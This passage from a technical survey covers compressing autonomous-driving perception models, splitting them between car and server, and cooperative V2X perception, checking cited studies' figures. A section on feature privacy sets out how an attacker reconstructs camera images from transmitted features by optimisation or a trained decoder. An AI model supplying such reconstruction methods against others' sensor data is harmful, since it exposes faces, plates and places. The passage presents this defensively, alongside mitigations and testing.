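A small draft model also sped up the reasoning by proposing eight tokens at once. The large model checks them together and accepts 5.6 on average, so it needs fewer passes when the text is predictable. This cut reasoning time from 171 to 58 ms. Finally, the system reuses results for four of the eight trajectory steps, since the path changes little in the middle steps.

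With all these changes and quantization, collisions in 100 simulated clips fell from 19% to 15% and departures from the road fell from 41% to 32%, but the wrong-lane measure worsened from 45% to 51%. With only 100 clips, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

### Losses that average accuracy can hide

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker et al., 2019) found that networks with very different numbers of parameters can have similar overall accuracy but differ greatly on a small subset of inputs. In driving, that subset may include the people most at risk. For example, the plain 8-bit version of PointPillars kept almost half its score for cars but almost none of it for cyclists and pedestrians.

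A compact model can lose accuracy on different classes in different datasets. In *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, a compact version of the detector SECOND lost 6.1 points for pedestrians on KITTI and only 0.7 for cyclists. On ONCE, another driving dataset, it gained 1.3 points for pedestrians. Even the KITTI loss may be due to training rather than size, because the compact model was trained on a mixture of clean and degraded scans. A full-size SECOND trained on such a mixture lost 3.6 points for cars on clean data, compared with 2.6 for the compact model.

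*Recti-Q* (2026) found that quantized models for robot perception could keep their accuracy on clean images and still become less robust to changed conditions. Training on degraded data helps small models too, but developers can't assume that a model that worked in fog or other bad weather before quantization will still work in it afterward.

Shrinking may also change how reliable the model's confidence scores are. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the boxes it reports with 80% confidence are correct. Average precision doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. If quantization halved every confidence score, average precision would stay the same, but a planner that discards boxes below 50% would discard almost all of them. Early exits also depend on confidence, so an overconfident model would stop too soon.

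Two changes to a model that controls the car can be harmless separately but cause a failure together. *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) tested a small control network in a simulator of toy-sized cars on five tasks, including following a lane, avoiding pedestrians and obeying a stop sign. Pruning the network from about 74,000 to 6,200 parameters made it fail all five. Distillation from the original network restored all five when the training examples came from every task, but only two when they came from the hardest task alone.

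Converting the restored network to 8 bits then made it fail both tasks with a stop sign. In most runs of the simpler task, the car stopped correctly but never moved off again. A version retrained for 8 bits drove through the stop line in half the runs of that task. The original network passed every task at 8 bits, and the pruned one passed every task at 16 bits. The version that ran the stop line would have scored better than the one that stayed stopped if they had been judged by how closely their commands matched the original network's. The network is tiny and perception stayed unchanged, so a full-size car may not fail in the same way, but the failures show why Irfan and colleagues recommend driving tests after every compression step.

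### Tests before release

Irfan and colleagues accept a network on a task only if it meets a fixed limit on every measure and is not worse than the original by more than a set margin. Developers can apply the same rule, with limits chosen before they see any results, to the following tests:

- **Speed:** Repeat the full timing test on the vehicle's computer with the compiled model. Measure accuracy on this version too, because the compiler may have changed the number formats.
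- **Classes:** Compare accuracy with the original for each class and distance, with separate limits for pedestrians and cyclists.
- **Degraded data:** Repeat the comparison in darkness, rain and fog and with failed sensors, including faults that were not in the training data.
- **Confidence:** Group the boxes by confidence and count how many are correct in each group, then adjust any thresholds that the planner or an early exit uses.
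- **Disagreements:** Run both models on unlabelled fleet recordings and review the frames where only the original detects something near the car's path. NVIDIA's *Generate trajectories, reasoning traces and auto labels* also suggests comparing the deployed model with a larger teacher, whose written reasoning can help show whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action.
- **Scene understanding:** If the model reasons in words, ask it about traffic lights, crossings and other road users, and compare its score with that of a model that always answers "yes".
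- **Driving:** After each compression step, test the model in simulation, including situations where the car must stop and then move off again. Eight successful runs out of eight, the number Irfan and colleagues used for each task, are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 31%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 independent runs without a failure.

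## Choosing where to split a model and what to send

When no model that fits in the vehicle is accurate enough, the vehicle can send part of the work to a server. It can send its sensor data, features from an intermediate layer of the model, or a finished list of objects. Processing the data further before sending it generally uses less uplink bandwidth, but it requires more computing in the vehicle, and the server can't recover what the vehicle has discarded.

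### From raw images to a list of objects

Raw images give the server the most information, but they need the most bandwidth. In the example from *AdaptAV* (2026), a single full-HD camera at 30 frames a second produces 1.5 gigabits per second. Video compression removes most of this data, largely by storing only the changes between frames. Encoding recordings from Waymo's dataset as H.264 video shrank them from 286 to 4.2 gigabytes. The server can run any model on the decoded video, and engineers can replace that model without changing anything in the vehicle.

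If the vehicle sends features instead, the server can only continue running the same network, so both computers need matching versions of it. Early features can also take up more space than the image. The first layer of ResNet, an image network used in many driving models, turns three colour channels into 64 at half the width and height, so it outputs more than five times as many numbers as it takes in. Deeper layers usually output less.

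A model can condense the scene further into scene tokens, short lists of numbers that each describe one object or one part of the scene. Its final output is a list of detected objects. The standard message for sharing this list uses 32 bytes per object (Hawlader, 2025, *Infrastructure Assisted Cooperative and Distributed Perception Strategies for Connected Vehicles*). A server can plan a route around the listed objects, but it can't find a pedestrian that the vehicle missed.

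The table compares the options for a car with six cameras. The video figure is six times the size of one simulated image of similar resolution, which Hawlader, Robinet and Frank (2024) measured in *Leveraging the edge and cloud for V2X-based real-time object detection*. Images of real streets contain more detail and would need more data. The bird's-eye-view figures come from *BEVCooper* (2025), in which simulated cars share their grids with one another.

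| What the vehicle sends | Size per frame (kB) | What it must compute first |
|---|---|---|
| Six raw images, 1,600 × 900 pixels | 25,900 | Nothing |
| The same images as medium-quality H.265 video | about 67 | Video encoding |
| Early image features, clipped and compressed | 51–131 | First one to five layers |
| Bird's-eye-view features | 512, or 8 if compressed 64 times | Image network and projection onto the grid |
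| 300 scene tokens of 256 16-bit numbers | 154 | Most of the network |
| List of 50 objects | 1.8 | The whole network |

The sizes don't fall steadily from top to bottom. Compressed video can be as small as early features, even though the vehicle runs no part of the neural network to produce it. A split network therefore has to improve on sending compressed video as well as on sending raw images.

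### Splitting an existing network

Split computing runs a network's layers up to the split point on one computer and the rest on another. Kang and colleagues automated the choice of split point in 2017 with Neurosurgeon, a scheduler that divides a network between a mobile device and the cloud, as *A Survey on Collaborative DNN Inference for Edge Intelligence* (2022) describes. It searches for the layer with the lowest cost in time or energy. *Autodidactic Neurosurgeon* (2021) breaks the delay for a split after layer p into three parts, which can be written as

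T(p) = t_vehicle(p) + S(p)/b + t_server(p)

Here S(p) is the size of the features at layer p and b is the uplink bandwidth. If p is 0, the vehicle sends its sensor data and the server runs the whole network. If p is the last layer, everything runs onboard. A split in between is faster than both only if the features there are small and the vehicle can compute them quickly. Many networks have no such layer, because their features become small only after most of the computing is done.

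The structure of the network also limits where it can be split. Many detectors have skip connections, which carry features from an early layer directly to a later one. Splitting across several of these connections requires sending several sets of features. To avoid this, Hawlader split the detector YOLOv5 after its fourth layer. Because compilers merge neighbouring layers, engineers should compile and time each half separately instead of adding up the times of single layers.

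### Trained bottlenecks

Later researchers redesigned networks to create a better place to split them. They inserted a bottleneck, a layer near the start that outputs very few numbers, and trained the network so that this small output keeps the information later layers need. If a layer outputs 256 channels and the bottleneck outputs eight, the vehicle sends 1/32 as much data.

A bottleneck can be trained by distillation, in which a new front part of the network learns to reproduce, after the bottleneck, the features that the original front part produces. *Split Computing and Early Exiting for Deep Learning Applications* (2021) cites a version of this method for an EfficientDet detector. Other methods train the bottleneck on the final task or on reconstructing its input, according to *SplitEE* (2023). Results from small test images are weak evidence about driving. *BottleFit* (2022) notes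 that an image of 32 by 32 pixels is so quick to send that compressing features is probably unnecessary.

Bird's-eye-view models have two natural places for a bottleneck. If engineers split the image network, the vehicle computes little but has to send features from every camera. If they split the model after it has merged the camera features into one grid, the vehicle sends less but has already done much of the computing. BEVCooper compresses this grid by a factor of 1 to 64, depending on available bandwidth. *Joint Quantization and Dynamic Partitioning for Context-Aware Edge Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a method that chooses the split point and the number format together, because both affect how much a vehicle must compute and send.

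### A BEVFormer model split between a car and a server

*Bandwidth-adaptive Cloud-Assisted 360-Degree 3D Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (Hawlader, Meireles and colleagues, 2026) splits BEVFormer between a Jetson Orin and a server with four V100 graphics cards at the University of Luxembourg. It uses a six-camera version of the model trained on nuScenes, without retraining it.

Running the whole model on the Orin took 673 ms. Compiling it with TensorRT cut this to 486 ms with 32-bit numbers (FP32), 257 ms with 16-bit numbers (FP16) and 194 ms with 8-bit numbers (FP8). The NDS was 0.52 for FP32 and FP16, and 0.51 for FP8. Broadcasting the results to nearby vehicles added about 5 ms, so even the FP8 version took about twice the 100 ms the team allowed.

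In the split version, the vehicle ran the first one to five layers of the image network and then clipped the features. It raised the lowest tenth of the values to the 10th percentile and lowered the highest tenth to the 90th. If those limits were 0.1 and 4, a value of 9 would become 4. The vehicle then compressed the features with zlib, a lossless program that shortens repeated patterns. Clipping helps zlib because it makes many values identical. The vehicle sent the result over a commercial mobile network, and the server finished the computation and returned the detected objects.

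| Split after layer | FP32: delay (ms) | FP32: NDS | FP16: delay (ms) | FP16: NDS | FP8: delay (ms) | FP8: NDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128.7 | 0.52 | 109.0 | 0.51 | 73.8 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 119.6 | 0.50 | 84.7 | 0.49 | 77.1 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 113.5 | 0.48 | 88.7 | 0.47 | 77.7 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 124.7 | 0.47 | 90.0 | 0.46 | 65.5 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 137.7 | 0.46 | 77.2 | 0.45 | 61.9 | 0.43 |

Splitting after layer 2 with FP16 gave a delay of 84.7 ms and an NDS of 0.49. The delay was less than half that of the fastest onboard version, with a loss of 0.02 in NDS. Splitting after layer 5 with FP8 cut the delay by another 23 ms but lowered the NDS to 0.43. A car at 60 mph travels only 0.6 metres in 23 ms, and the FP16 version already met the deadline, so the extra speed is useful only when the network is slower.

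The paper's headline figure is a 72% cut in delay compared with onboard computing at the same number format, which matches the average saving of the fastest split for each format. The figure does not reflect the considerable loss of accuracy with these three splits, which score 0.48, 0.45 and 0.43, compared with 0.52, 0.52 and 0.51 for the onboard versions.

Clipping seems to cause much of this loss. The score fell from 0.52 at layer 1 to 0.46 at layer 5 even with FP32 features, which are not rounded to fewer bits. Hawlader and colleagues suggest that deeper features are more condensed, so discarding part of them does more harm. They used the same clipping percentiles at every layer. Milder clipping at the deeper layers might recover some accuracy, but it would make the upload larger.

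### Checking the study's figures

The feature sizes in the paper don't match its bit rates. It lists 52 megabytes for FP32 features after layer 1, before clipping and compression, and 520 megabits per second (Mbit/s) for sending them ten times a second. But a megabyte is eight megabits, so the rate would be 4,160 Mbit/s. Either the sizes are really in megabits or the rates are in megabytes per second.

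The measured delays fit the smaller amount of data. The paper gives a rate of 10.5 Mbit/s for this split after compression, or 1.05 megabits per frame. The uplink on the test route averaged 25 to 35 Mbit/s, and at 30 Mbit/s a frame of that size takes 35 ms to upload. The measured upload took 66 ms, which leaves a plausible 31 ms for other network delays. At the same speed, a frame eight times as large would take 280 ms.

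Other figures in the paper are harder to explain. Moving from 32 to 16 bits should halve the size of the features, but the paper gives 52 megabytes at 32 bits and 43 at 16. It reports that clipping and compression saved 97% with FP32, 90% with FP16 and 80% with FP8, whereas its bit rates imply 97 to 98% for all three. A 97% saving leaves about one bit for each 32-bit number. Since clipping doesn't change the middle 80% of the values, lossless compression could save that much only if nearly all of those values were identical, for example zero. That would be unusual so early in an image network. An engineer should count the bytes the vehicle sends before relying on these rates.

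The accuracy scores come from nuScenes recordings, while the team measured the delays separately on the road in Luxembourg. The scores therefore don't account for lost data or for how objects move while a result is on its way. The vehicle used UDP, a protocol that doesn't resend missing packets. A 1.05-megabit frame fills about 90 packets, so if one packet in 1,000 went missing at random, about 9% of frames would arrive incomplete.

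Small differences between splits may also be due to chance. With FP8, splitting after layer 3 produced a third less data per frame than splitting after layer 1, but the upload took 11 ms longer. The team ran each experiment five times. *Cloud-Assisted 360-Degree 3D Perception for Autonomous Vehicles Using V2X Communication*, an earlier version of the study by Hawlader, Robinet and colleagues, also gives two different accuracy figures for FP8 at layer 1, an NDS of 0.50 in the text and 0.47 in the table.

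The onboard baseline may soon be out of date. *FlashBEV* (2026) makes the projection of camera features onto the ground grid 5.2 times as fast, and its method also works for BEVFormer. *Fast-BEV++* (2025) runs 3.9 times as fast as its predecessor on an Orin chip. The small version of BEVFormer is also worth timing onboard before building a system that depends on a network, because it scored 0.479 in the robustness tests by Xie and colleagues, more than most of the split versions here.

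### Choosing a split for a 100 ms deadline

Hawlader and colleagues also propose changing the split and the number format as the bandwidth changes. Before each frame, the car estimates its bandwidth and calculates the delay for each of the 15 combinations of split and format. It then picks the most accurate one that meets the deadline, or the fastest if none does. Each delay is the data size divided by the bandwidth, plus the measured times for everything except the upload. The table applies this method to six of the combinations.

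| Split | NDS | Time without upload (ms) | Data per frame (megabits) | Total at 30 Mbit/s (ms) | Total at 10 Mbit/s (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, layer 1 | 0.52 | 62.9 | 1.05 | 98 | 168 |
| FP16, layer 1 | 0.51 | 51.4 | 0.90 | 81 | 141 |
| FP16, layer 2 | 0.49 | 45.4 | 0.66 | 67 | 111 |
| FP16, layer 3 | 0.47 | 44.5 | 0.56 | 63 | 100.5 |
| FP16, layer 4 | 0.46 | 47.7 | 0.46 | 63 | 94 |
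| FP8, layer 5 | 0.43 | 32.1 | 0.41 | 46 | 73 |

At 30 Mbit/s, the car can use the most accurate combination, FP32 at layer 1, with 2 ms to spare. At 10 Mbit/s, FP16 at layer 3 misses the deadline by 0.5 ms, so the car has to use layer 4, where the NDS is 0.46.

Both choices are too optimistic because uploads take longer than the time calculated from data size and bandwidth. In the road test, FP32 at layer 1 took 129 ms rather than 98 ms. Across all 15 combinations, the measured uploads averaged 24 ms longer than this formula gives at 30 Mbit/s. Adding 24 ms changes the choice to FP16 at layer 2 for the faster connection (91 ms, NDS 0.49) and FP8 at layer 5 for the slower one (97 ms, NDS 0.43). Even these choices leave little spare time if a result is slower than average.

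To estimate the benefit of adapting, the team recorded the uplink bandwidth every second during an 11-minute drive in Porto. It averaged 25.8 Mbit/s, with a standard deviation of 12.1 Mbit/s. They calculated which combination the method would have chosen each second. With a 100 ms deadline, the average NDS was about 15% higher than with the fixed choice that missed the fewest deadlines, FP8 at layer 5. If perception could use only half the bandwidth, the gain was 10%. It was almost zero with a deadline of 50 ms and 20% with one of 250 ms.

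These gains look large partly because the fixed choice is one of the least accurate. A 15% improvement on 0.43 is about 0.49, which FP16 at layer 2 achieves without adapting. By the study's formula, that split meets the deadline if the uplink provides at least 12 Mbit/s, while FP8 at layer 5 needs only 6 Mbit/s. Compared with always using FP16 at layer 2, adapting would therefore mainly reduce late results when the bandwidth is between 6 and 12 Mbit/s. The calculation also treats the bandwidth in each second as known, whereas a car would have to predict it.

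### Compressed video as an alternative to features

The Luxembourg group has also tested sending video to a server that runs the whole model. In the 2024 study, Hawlader and colleagues trained YOLOv5 detectors on simulated street scenes and estimated network delays with a 5G simulator. An onboard computer ran a small model, while the server ran a large one on images with twice the width and height. The video encoder could refer only to earlier frames, because waiting for later ones would add delay.

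| Where the model ran and what it received | Data per frame (kB) | Delay (ms) | AP, pedestrians (%) | AP, vehicles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, small model | – | 19.5 | 30 | 79 |
| Server, raw images | 4,920 | 521.7 | 81 | 89 |
| Server, medium JPEG | 126 | 40.7 | 65 | 88 |
| Server, medium H.265 | 11.2 | 30.2 | 69 | 84 |
| Server, low H.265 | 4.7 | 28.7 | 51 | 82 |
| Server, very low H.265 | 0.7 | 27.8 | 3 | 23 |

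With medium-quality H.265 compression, the server scored more than twice as high as the onboard model on pedestrians and took only 11 ms longer. The paper reports an mAP of 0.82 for this setting, against 0.64 onboard, though the setting's scores for pedestrians, vehicles and traffic lights average 0.78. Compression reduced the score for pedestrians more than for vehicles because pedestrians are smaller in the image. Lowering the quality from medium to low saved less than 2 ms and lowered the pedestrian score by 18 points. The simulation used a stationary vehicle and a very fast network, so delays on a real road would be longer.

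In a later test in Luxembourg, Hawlader sent full-HD video from one front camera over a commercial mobile network. With medium H.265, getting a result took 40.8 ms and the mAP was 0.89, the same as with lossless video, which took more than 450 ms. A small onboard model took 36.4 ms, including the broadcast to other vehicles, but its mAP was 0.69.

Hawlader also tested features from a large YOLOv5 model, using the same simulated scenes and a similar network simulation. The vehicle clipped the features and quantized them to between two and 16 levels, so each value took at most four bits instead of 32. Accuracy remained fairly good with eight or 16 levels but dropped with two or four. Delays ranged from about 60 to 100 ms. Stronger zlib compression could increase the delay, because the small onboard computer took longer to compress the features.

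Video did better under similar conditions. In the 2024 study, a large YOLOv5 model with the same input resolution received medium-quality JPEG images and returned results in 44 ms with an mAP of 0.66, although it ran on a slower remote computer. The two experiments were separate and each used one camera, so they don't show whether video would also do better for BEVFormer. But they suggest trying six video streams before splitting the model. The server could then run BEVFormer unmodified, and the vehicle would need only a video encoder.

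Any such test should report results for each object class separately. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) found that low-quality H.265 compression made bicycles almost undetectable and that H.265 generally harmed detection more than the older H.264.

### What features reveal about the original images

Features look meaningless to a person, but they can reveal faces, number plates and places. Someone who has the vehicle's half of the network, M, can search for an image x whose features match the ones the vehicle sent, h:

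x* = argmin ( ‖M(x) − h‖² + λ · TV(x) )

The first term measures the mismatch between the features. The total variation (TV) term penalises noisy images, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) describes this attack and a faster one that trains a decoder to turn features directly into images.

An attacker can build the decoder without knowing how the network works. *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) assumes only that the attacker can run images through the vehicle's half of the network and collect the resulting features. *Quantized-Tinyllava* (2025) used 5,000 pairs of images and features in an attack on a vision-language model.

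The reconstruction is usually not exact, because the network discards some detail. A decoder has to generate whatever the features don't determine (*Conditioning Source and Velocity*, 2026). A sharp-looking face or number plate may therefore be partly invented, which makes such images unreliable as evidence after a crash. Reconstruction also has legitimate uses, such as letting a person view the scene or running a different vision model on it.

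Encryption protects features on their way to the server, but the server's operator still has to decrypt them to finish the computation. Developers can train the vehicle's part of the model to produce features from which the camera images are harder to reconstruct, or remove parts of the features before sending them. They should then train their own decoder to see how much of the images it can still recover, and recheck detection accuracy. Without such a test, an operator should protect stored features as carefully as the camera images.

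## Using roadside units and other vehicles

A server that receives images or features from a car is still limited to the car's view. If a parked lorry hides a child from the car's cameras, no model on the server can detect the child, but a roadside unit across the junction may be able to. Cooperative perception means combining what several vehicles or roadside units see.

### What a second viewpoint adds

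*DAIR-V2X* (2022) measured the benefit with lidar recordings from a car and from roadside sensors at intersections in Beijing. It counts objects visible from either viewpoint, so the car can't find all of them alone. The car's lidar scored an average precision (AP) of 31.3. Adding the roadside unit's list of detected objects raised this to 41.9, although the roadside lidar scored only 17.6 alone. Adding the roadside unit's raw lidar data instead raised the score to 50.0. For objects 50 to 100 metres from the car, adding the raw data raised the score from 12.6 to 33.1.

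A roadside unit can also send its results directly to the car by radio, without a base station or a distant data centre. In Hawlader, Robinet and Frank's Luxembourg road test (*Cooperative Perception Using V2X Communications*), these messages took 1.5 to 6 ms to arrive.

Other cars can also provide a second viewpoint, but only if they are nearby and have compatible radios. If one car in ten can share what it sees and ten cars are within range, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them can share its view, though the lorry may block that car's view too.

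### Sharing raw data, features or object lists

Views can be fused, or combined, at three stages. Early fusion combines raw sensor data before detection, intermediate fusion combines features, and late fusion combines lists of detected objects. *Flow-Based Feature Fusion for Vehicle-Infrastructure Cooperative 3D Object Detection* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) compared all three on DAIR-V2X, using roadside data that was 200 ms old.

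Both AP columns cover only cars. A detection counts as correct if the predicted and real boxes overlap enough, with overlap measured as the area or volume they share divided by the total they cover. The data rates assume ten frames a second.

| What the roadside unit sends | Data per frame (kB) | Data rate (Mbit/s) | AP from above, overlap 0.5 | AP in 3D, overlap 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 52.2 | – |
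| Object list | 0.5 | 0.04 | 58.1 | 36.5 |
| Features (DiscoNet) | 120 | 9.6 | 58.2 | 28.6 |
| Features with predicted motion (FFNet) | 120 | 9.6 | 63.2 | 31.7 |
| The same, compressed further | 17 | 1.4 | 62.9 | 31.2 |
| Raw lidar data | 1,400 | 112 | 61.1 | 38.2 |

Object lists and raw data both score higher than FFNet, the model by Yu and colleagues, when the three-dimensional boxes have to fit closely. Their conclusion that FFNet outperforms all the other methods therefore holds only for the looser test. An object list also needs less than a thirtieth as much data as even the compressed features.

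*Where2comm* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) reduced the data by sending features only from the parts of the map most likely to contain objects. The receiving car can also request features from areas it is unsure about. With about 190 kB per frame, average precision on DAIR-V2X rose from 50.0 without sharing to 55.8 at an overlap threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7 it fell from 43.6 to 42.4, so sharing helped the car find more vehicles but not place them accurately. Improving both scores took about 300 kB per frame, or 24 Mbit/s. These sizes are for uncompressed 32-bit numbers, so quantization could reduce them.

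Feature sharing is also hard to introduce across different makes of car. *SimBEV2X* (2026) notes that the method normally requires every participant to use the same feature extractor, and that accuracy drops sharply otherwise. Object lists are easier to standardise because they work with any sensor or model.

### The collective perception message

The European standards body ETSI has defined a format for sharing object lists, called the collective perception message. Each message contains the sender's position and the time, and can also describe the sender's sensors and the areas they cover. It lists each object's identifier, type and position, and can include details such as speed and confidence.

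In *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety*, Todisco, Andreani and colleagues (2026) count 13 bytes for each object's basic information, compared with 32 bytes in Hawlader's more detailed version. At 13 bytes per object, a message with 40 objects takes about 660 bytes, including headers and security data.

The message leaves out the images, lidar points and features behind each detection, so the receiver can't check the detections with a better model. Object identifiers are unique only within each sender's messages, as *Track-to-Track Association for Collective Perception based on Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes, so the receiver has to work out whether object 7 from one sender is the same as object 12 from another.

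Senders also omit some objects on purpose to save radio capacity. They transmit every 0.1 to 1 second, and the 2023 rules let them skip vehicles that have barely moved since the last report. A receiver that has just arrived may therefore wait up to a second to learn about a stationary car.

A 2026 draft gives priority to the most valuable objects, according to Todisco and colleagues. They simulated a busy motorway with 150 vehicles per kilometre, all sending messages. Reception worsened fastest with distance when each car reported everything it saw every 100 ms. It held up better when cars sent messages of at most 400 bytes every 200 ms, with the most valuable objects first. By their byte counts, such a message has room for 20 objects, but only eight when it includes the sender's full security certificate, which happens once a second. They valued objects by their distance from the sender,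 though a more distant object may matter more to the receiver.

### Aligning clocks and positions

If a roadside unit measures a car travelling at 15 m/s and another vehicle uses that measurement 200 ms later, the car has moved three metres in the meantime. For a car 4.5 metres long, the old box and the true position have an intersection over union of only 0.2, which fails even the looser test above. The receiver may then treat the old box as a second car, three metres behind the real one.

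The receiver can correct this by moving the box forward by the car's speed times the age of the measurement, which is 15 m/s × 0.2 s = 3 metres. If the car has been braking at 6 m/s² since the measurement, the prediction is off by only 0.12 metres. An error of 1 m/s in the measured speed adds another 0.2 metres.

Speed measurements can be much worse than that. *DAIR-V2X* estimated speed from two consecutive roadside frames, 100 ms apart. If each position is typically wrong by 0.3 metres, the speed is wrong by about 4 m/s, which causes an error of 0.85 metres in a position predicted 200 ms ahead. This may be why prediction helped so little with object lists. Data two frames old lowered AP from 41.9 to 35.3, and prediction raised it only to 36.7.

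FFNet predicts the features instead. The roadside unit sends its features F and their estimated rate of change F′, and the car calculates

F(t + Δt) ≈ F(t) + Δt × F′(t)

With data 200 ms old, prediction kept AP at 63.2, compared with 63.5 for fresh data. Without prediction, AP fell to 57.9. At 500 ms, AP fell by 4.4 points with prediction and 9.4 without it.

Prediction works only if the receiver can determine how old the data is. If two clocks differ by 50 ms, a car at 15 m/s appears 0.75 metres out of place, and the receiver gets no indication of the error. *CooperScene* (Wu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by setting every clock from satellite signals.

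Positions and headings must also be accurate, because the receiver uses those of both parties to convert each reported position to its own coordinates. A heading error of one degree shifts an object 50 metres away by 0.9 metres. Wu and colleagues started from precise satellite positions and then shifted the lidar scans until they matched, which left an error of about 0.2 metres in most frames.

### Matching objects and weighing conflicting reports

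The receiver then matches reports that describe the same object. *DAIR-V2X* calculates the distance between each object in one list and each object in the other, then pairs them to minimize the total distance. Small errors can cause wrong pairs when pedestrians walk close together, and one object may appear twice if its reports are too far apart to match.

In *UrbanIng-V2X* (2025), mAP at an intersection that was not in the training data fell from 22.1 without sharing to 14.3 with combined object lists. The study attributes this drop to difficulties in matching the lists. Combining raw data scored 25.8, and the feature-sharing model F-Cooper scored 28.9. Pedestrians remained very hard to detect, and none of these methods scored above 6.0 on them.

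Matched reports rarely agree exactly. A common approach is to weight each position by the inverse of its variance:

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

If the car measures an object at 20.0 metres with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and a roadside unit reports 20.9 metres with a standard deviation of 0.6 metres, weighting each measurement by the inverse of its variance gives 20.1 metres. This method assumes independent errors, so the calculated uncertainty is too small if two cars relay the same roadside report and the receiver counts it twice.

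The receiving car needs to keep track of which areas each sensor can see, because averaging doesn't help when another source reports a pedestrian and the car detects none. If the car has a clear view of that spot, the report is probably false. If a lorry blocks the view, the car's failure to detect anyone is no evidence against the report.

### Tests with late, misplaced and missing data

*V2X-ViT* (2022) used simulated traffic to show that sharing perception data can be worse than not sharing it. The errors in the table are a 100 ms delay and random inaccuracies, typically 0.2 metres in position and 0.2 degrees in heading.

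| Method | AP at overlap 0.7, no errors | AP at overlap 0.7, with errors |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.402 | 0.402 |
| Object lists | 0.620 | 0.307 |
| Raw lidar data | 0.710 | 0.384 |
| V2X-ViT (features) | 0.712 | 0.614 |

On DAIR-V2X, by contrast, combining the car's detections with object lists that were one frame late still scored 40.2, against 31.3 for the car alone. That test required less overlap between detected and true boxes and added no position errors. The merging method may also matter, because the V2X-ViT study kept only the most confident of several overlapping boxes, so an old box from another sender could replace the car's own correct one.

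Newer methods cope better with such errors on real recordings. In *Sparse2comm* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the sender transmits random patches of features from each object, about 1% of the usual data. The receiver's network learns to fill in the missing patches, and it handles lost packets the same way. It then predicts motion and corrects remaining position errors. With packet loss, delay and position errors combined, average precision on DAIR-V2X was 15.8 points higher than the best earlier method at an overlap threshold of 0.5, and 9.4 points higher at 0.7. On recordings from two cars, the gains were 11.1 and 7.3 points.

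*LR-V2X* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) also reconstructs missing features, using the receiving car's own view as a guide. The model had the best overall mAP on two real datasets when 90% of packets were missing, and it sent 64 times less data than models that share full feature maps. In both systems the network fills in features it did not receive, so developers should also test whether it detects objects that aren't there.

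Making a model robust to long delays can reduce its accuracy when delays are short. At irregular delays of 500 ms, the model in *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception* (2026) lost 0.029 in average precision (AP), compared with 0.058 for a competing model. The competing model was more accurate when data was fresh or only slightly late. The method in *Send Less, Perceive More* (2026) outperformed earlier ones at delays up to 400 ms and at position errors up to 0.4 metres, but the paper tested delays and position errors separately.

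*Pragmatic Heterogeneous Collaborative Perception via Generative Communication Mechanism* (2025) found that sharing still helped when up to 40% of a message was missing. When more was missing, sharing could reduce accuracy.

### Delay and loss on real radios

The short delays in Luxembourg come from a test with one moving car and one stationary receiver, so no other cars competed for the radio channel. The team sent 4,000 collective perception messages and reported a 7% loss. Transmission was reliable up to 150 metres, and the maximum range was about 400 metres.

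Wu and colleagues tested a busier channel in California, with three cars and a roadside unit. To keep messages small, each car sent only a reduced set of lidar points from inside the labelled boxes. The radios lost 38% of packets, and delay averaged 31 ms. This loss is close to the 40% limit above, although the earlier test removed parts of features rather than lidar points.

The team also measured how well models that share features would perform over these radios. The table shows mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.5 for a car that receives data from the two other cars and the roadside unit. Single cars scored 0.18 to 0.24 with two simpler detectors.

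| Model | Data per frame (MB) | Delay (seconds) | mAP, unlimited network | mAP, real radios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2VNet | 30 | 107 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| V2X-ViT | 1.01 | 10.0 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| ERMVP | 1.04 | 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| CoSDH | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

CoSDH did best over the real radios because it sent the least. But a car at 15 m/s travels 13 metres in 0.9 seconds, so much of CoSDH's advantage probably comes from parked or slow cars. A better onboard model would also narrow the gap, since the lidar version of BEVFusion scored 0.38 in three dimensions without any sharing.

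The delays for ERMVP and CoSDH are probably too short. For every number of partners, they equal the data size divided by exactly 1.6 Mbit/s, as if extra senders didn't slow the channel. But with three partners, V2X-ViT's data arrived at only 0.8 Mbit/s. At that rate, CoSDH would need about 1.8 seconds to send its data.

At 1.6 Mbit/s, a sender can transmit 20 kB in 100 ms. That is enough for an object list or the features from the most compressed version of FFNet, but not for the other features or raw data in the DAIR-V2X comparison. Several senders would have to share that capacity.

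### Roadside programmes

China has the most ambitious programme. In July 2024, its industry ministry and four other government bodies selected 20 cities and groups of cities to pilot "vehicle-road-cloud integration", which links cars, roadside sensors and shared computing.

Todisco and colleagues report that carmakers have sold more than 2 million vehicles in Europe with ITS-G5, a short-range radio based on Wi-Fi, but they describe deployment as in its infancy. The first generation of services mainly shares a vehicle's position and warnings about hazards such as roadworks, rather than what its sensors detect. China and the United States favour C-V2X, a family of radios based on mobile phone standards, so a carmaker may need different equipment for different markets.

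In its 2024 deployment plan, the US Department of Transportation aimed to cover 20% of the National Highway System by 2028 and all of it by 2036. Japan began night-time trials in March 2025 on about 100 km of the Shin-Tomei Expressway, where roadside equipment sends information about merging traffic to self-driving lorries. A roadside radio may have no camera or lidar, so the length of road covered doesn't show how many places offer cooperative perception.

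### Whether vehicles should rely on roadside equipment

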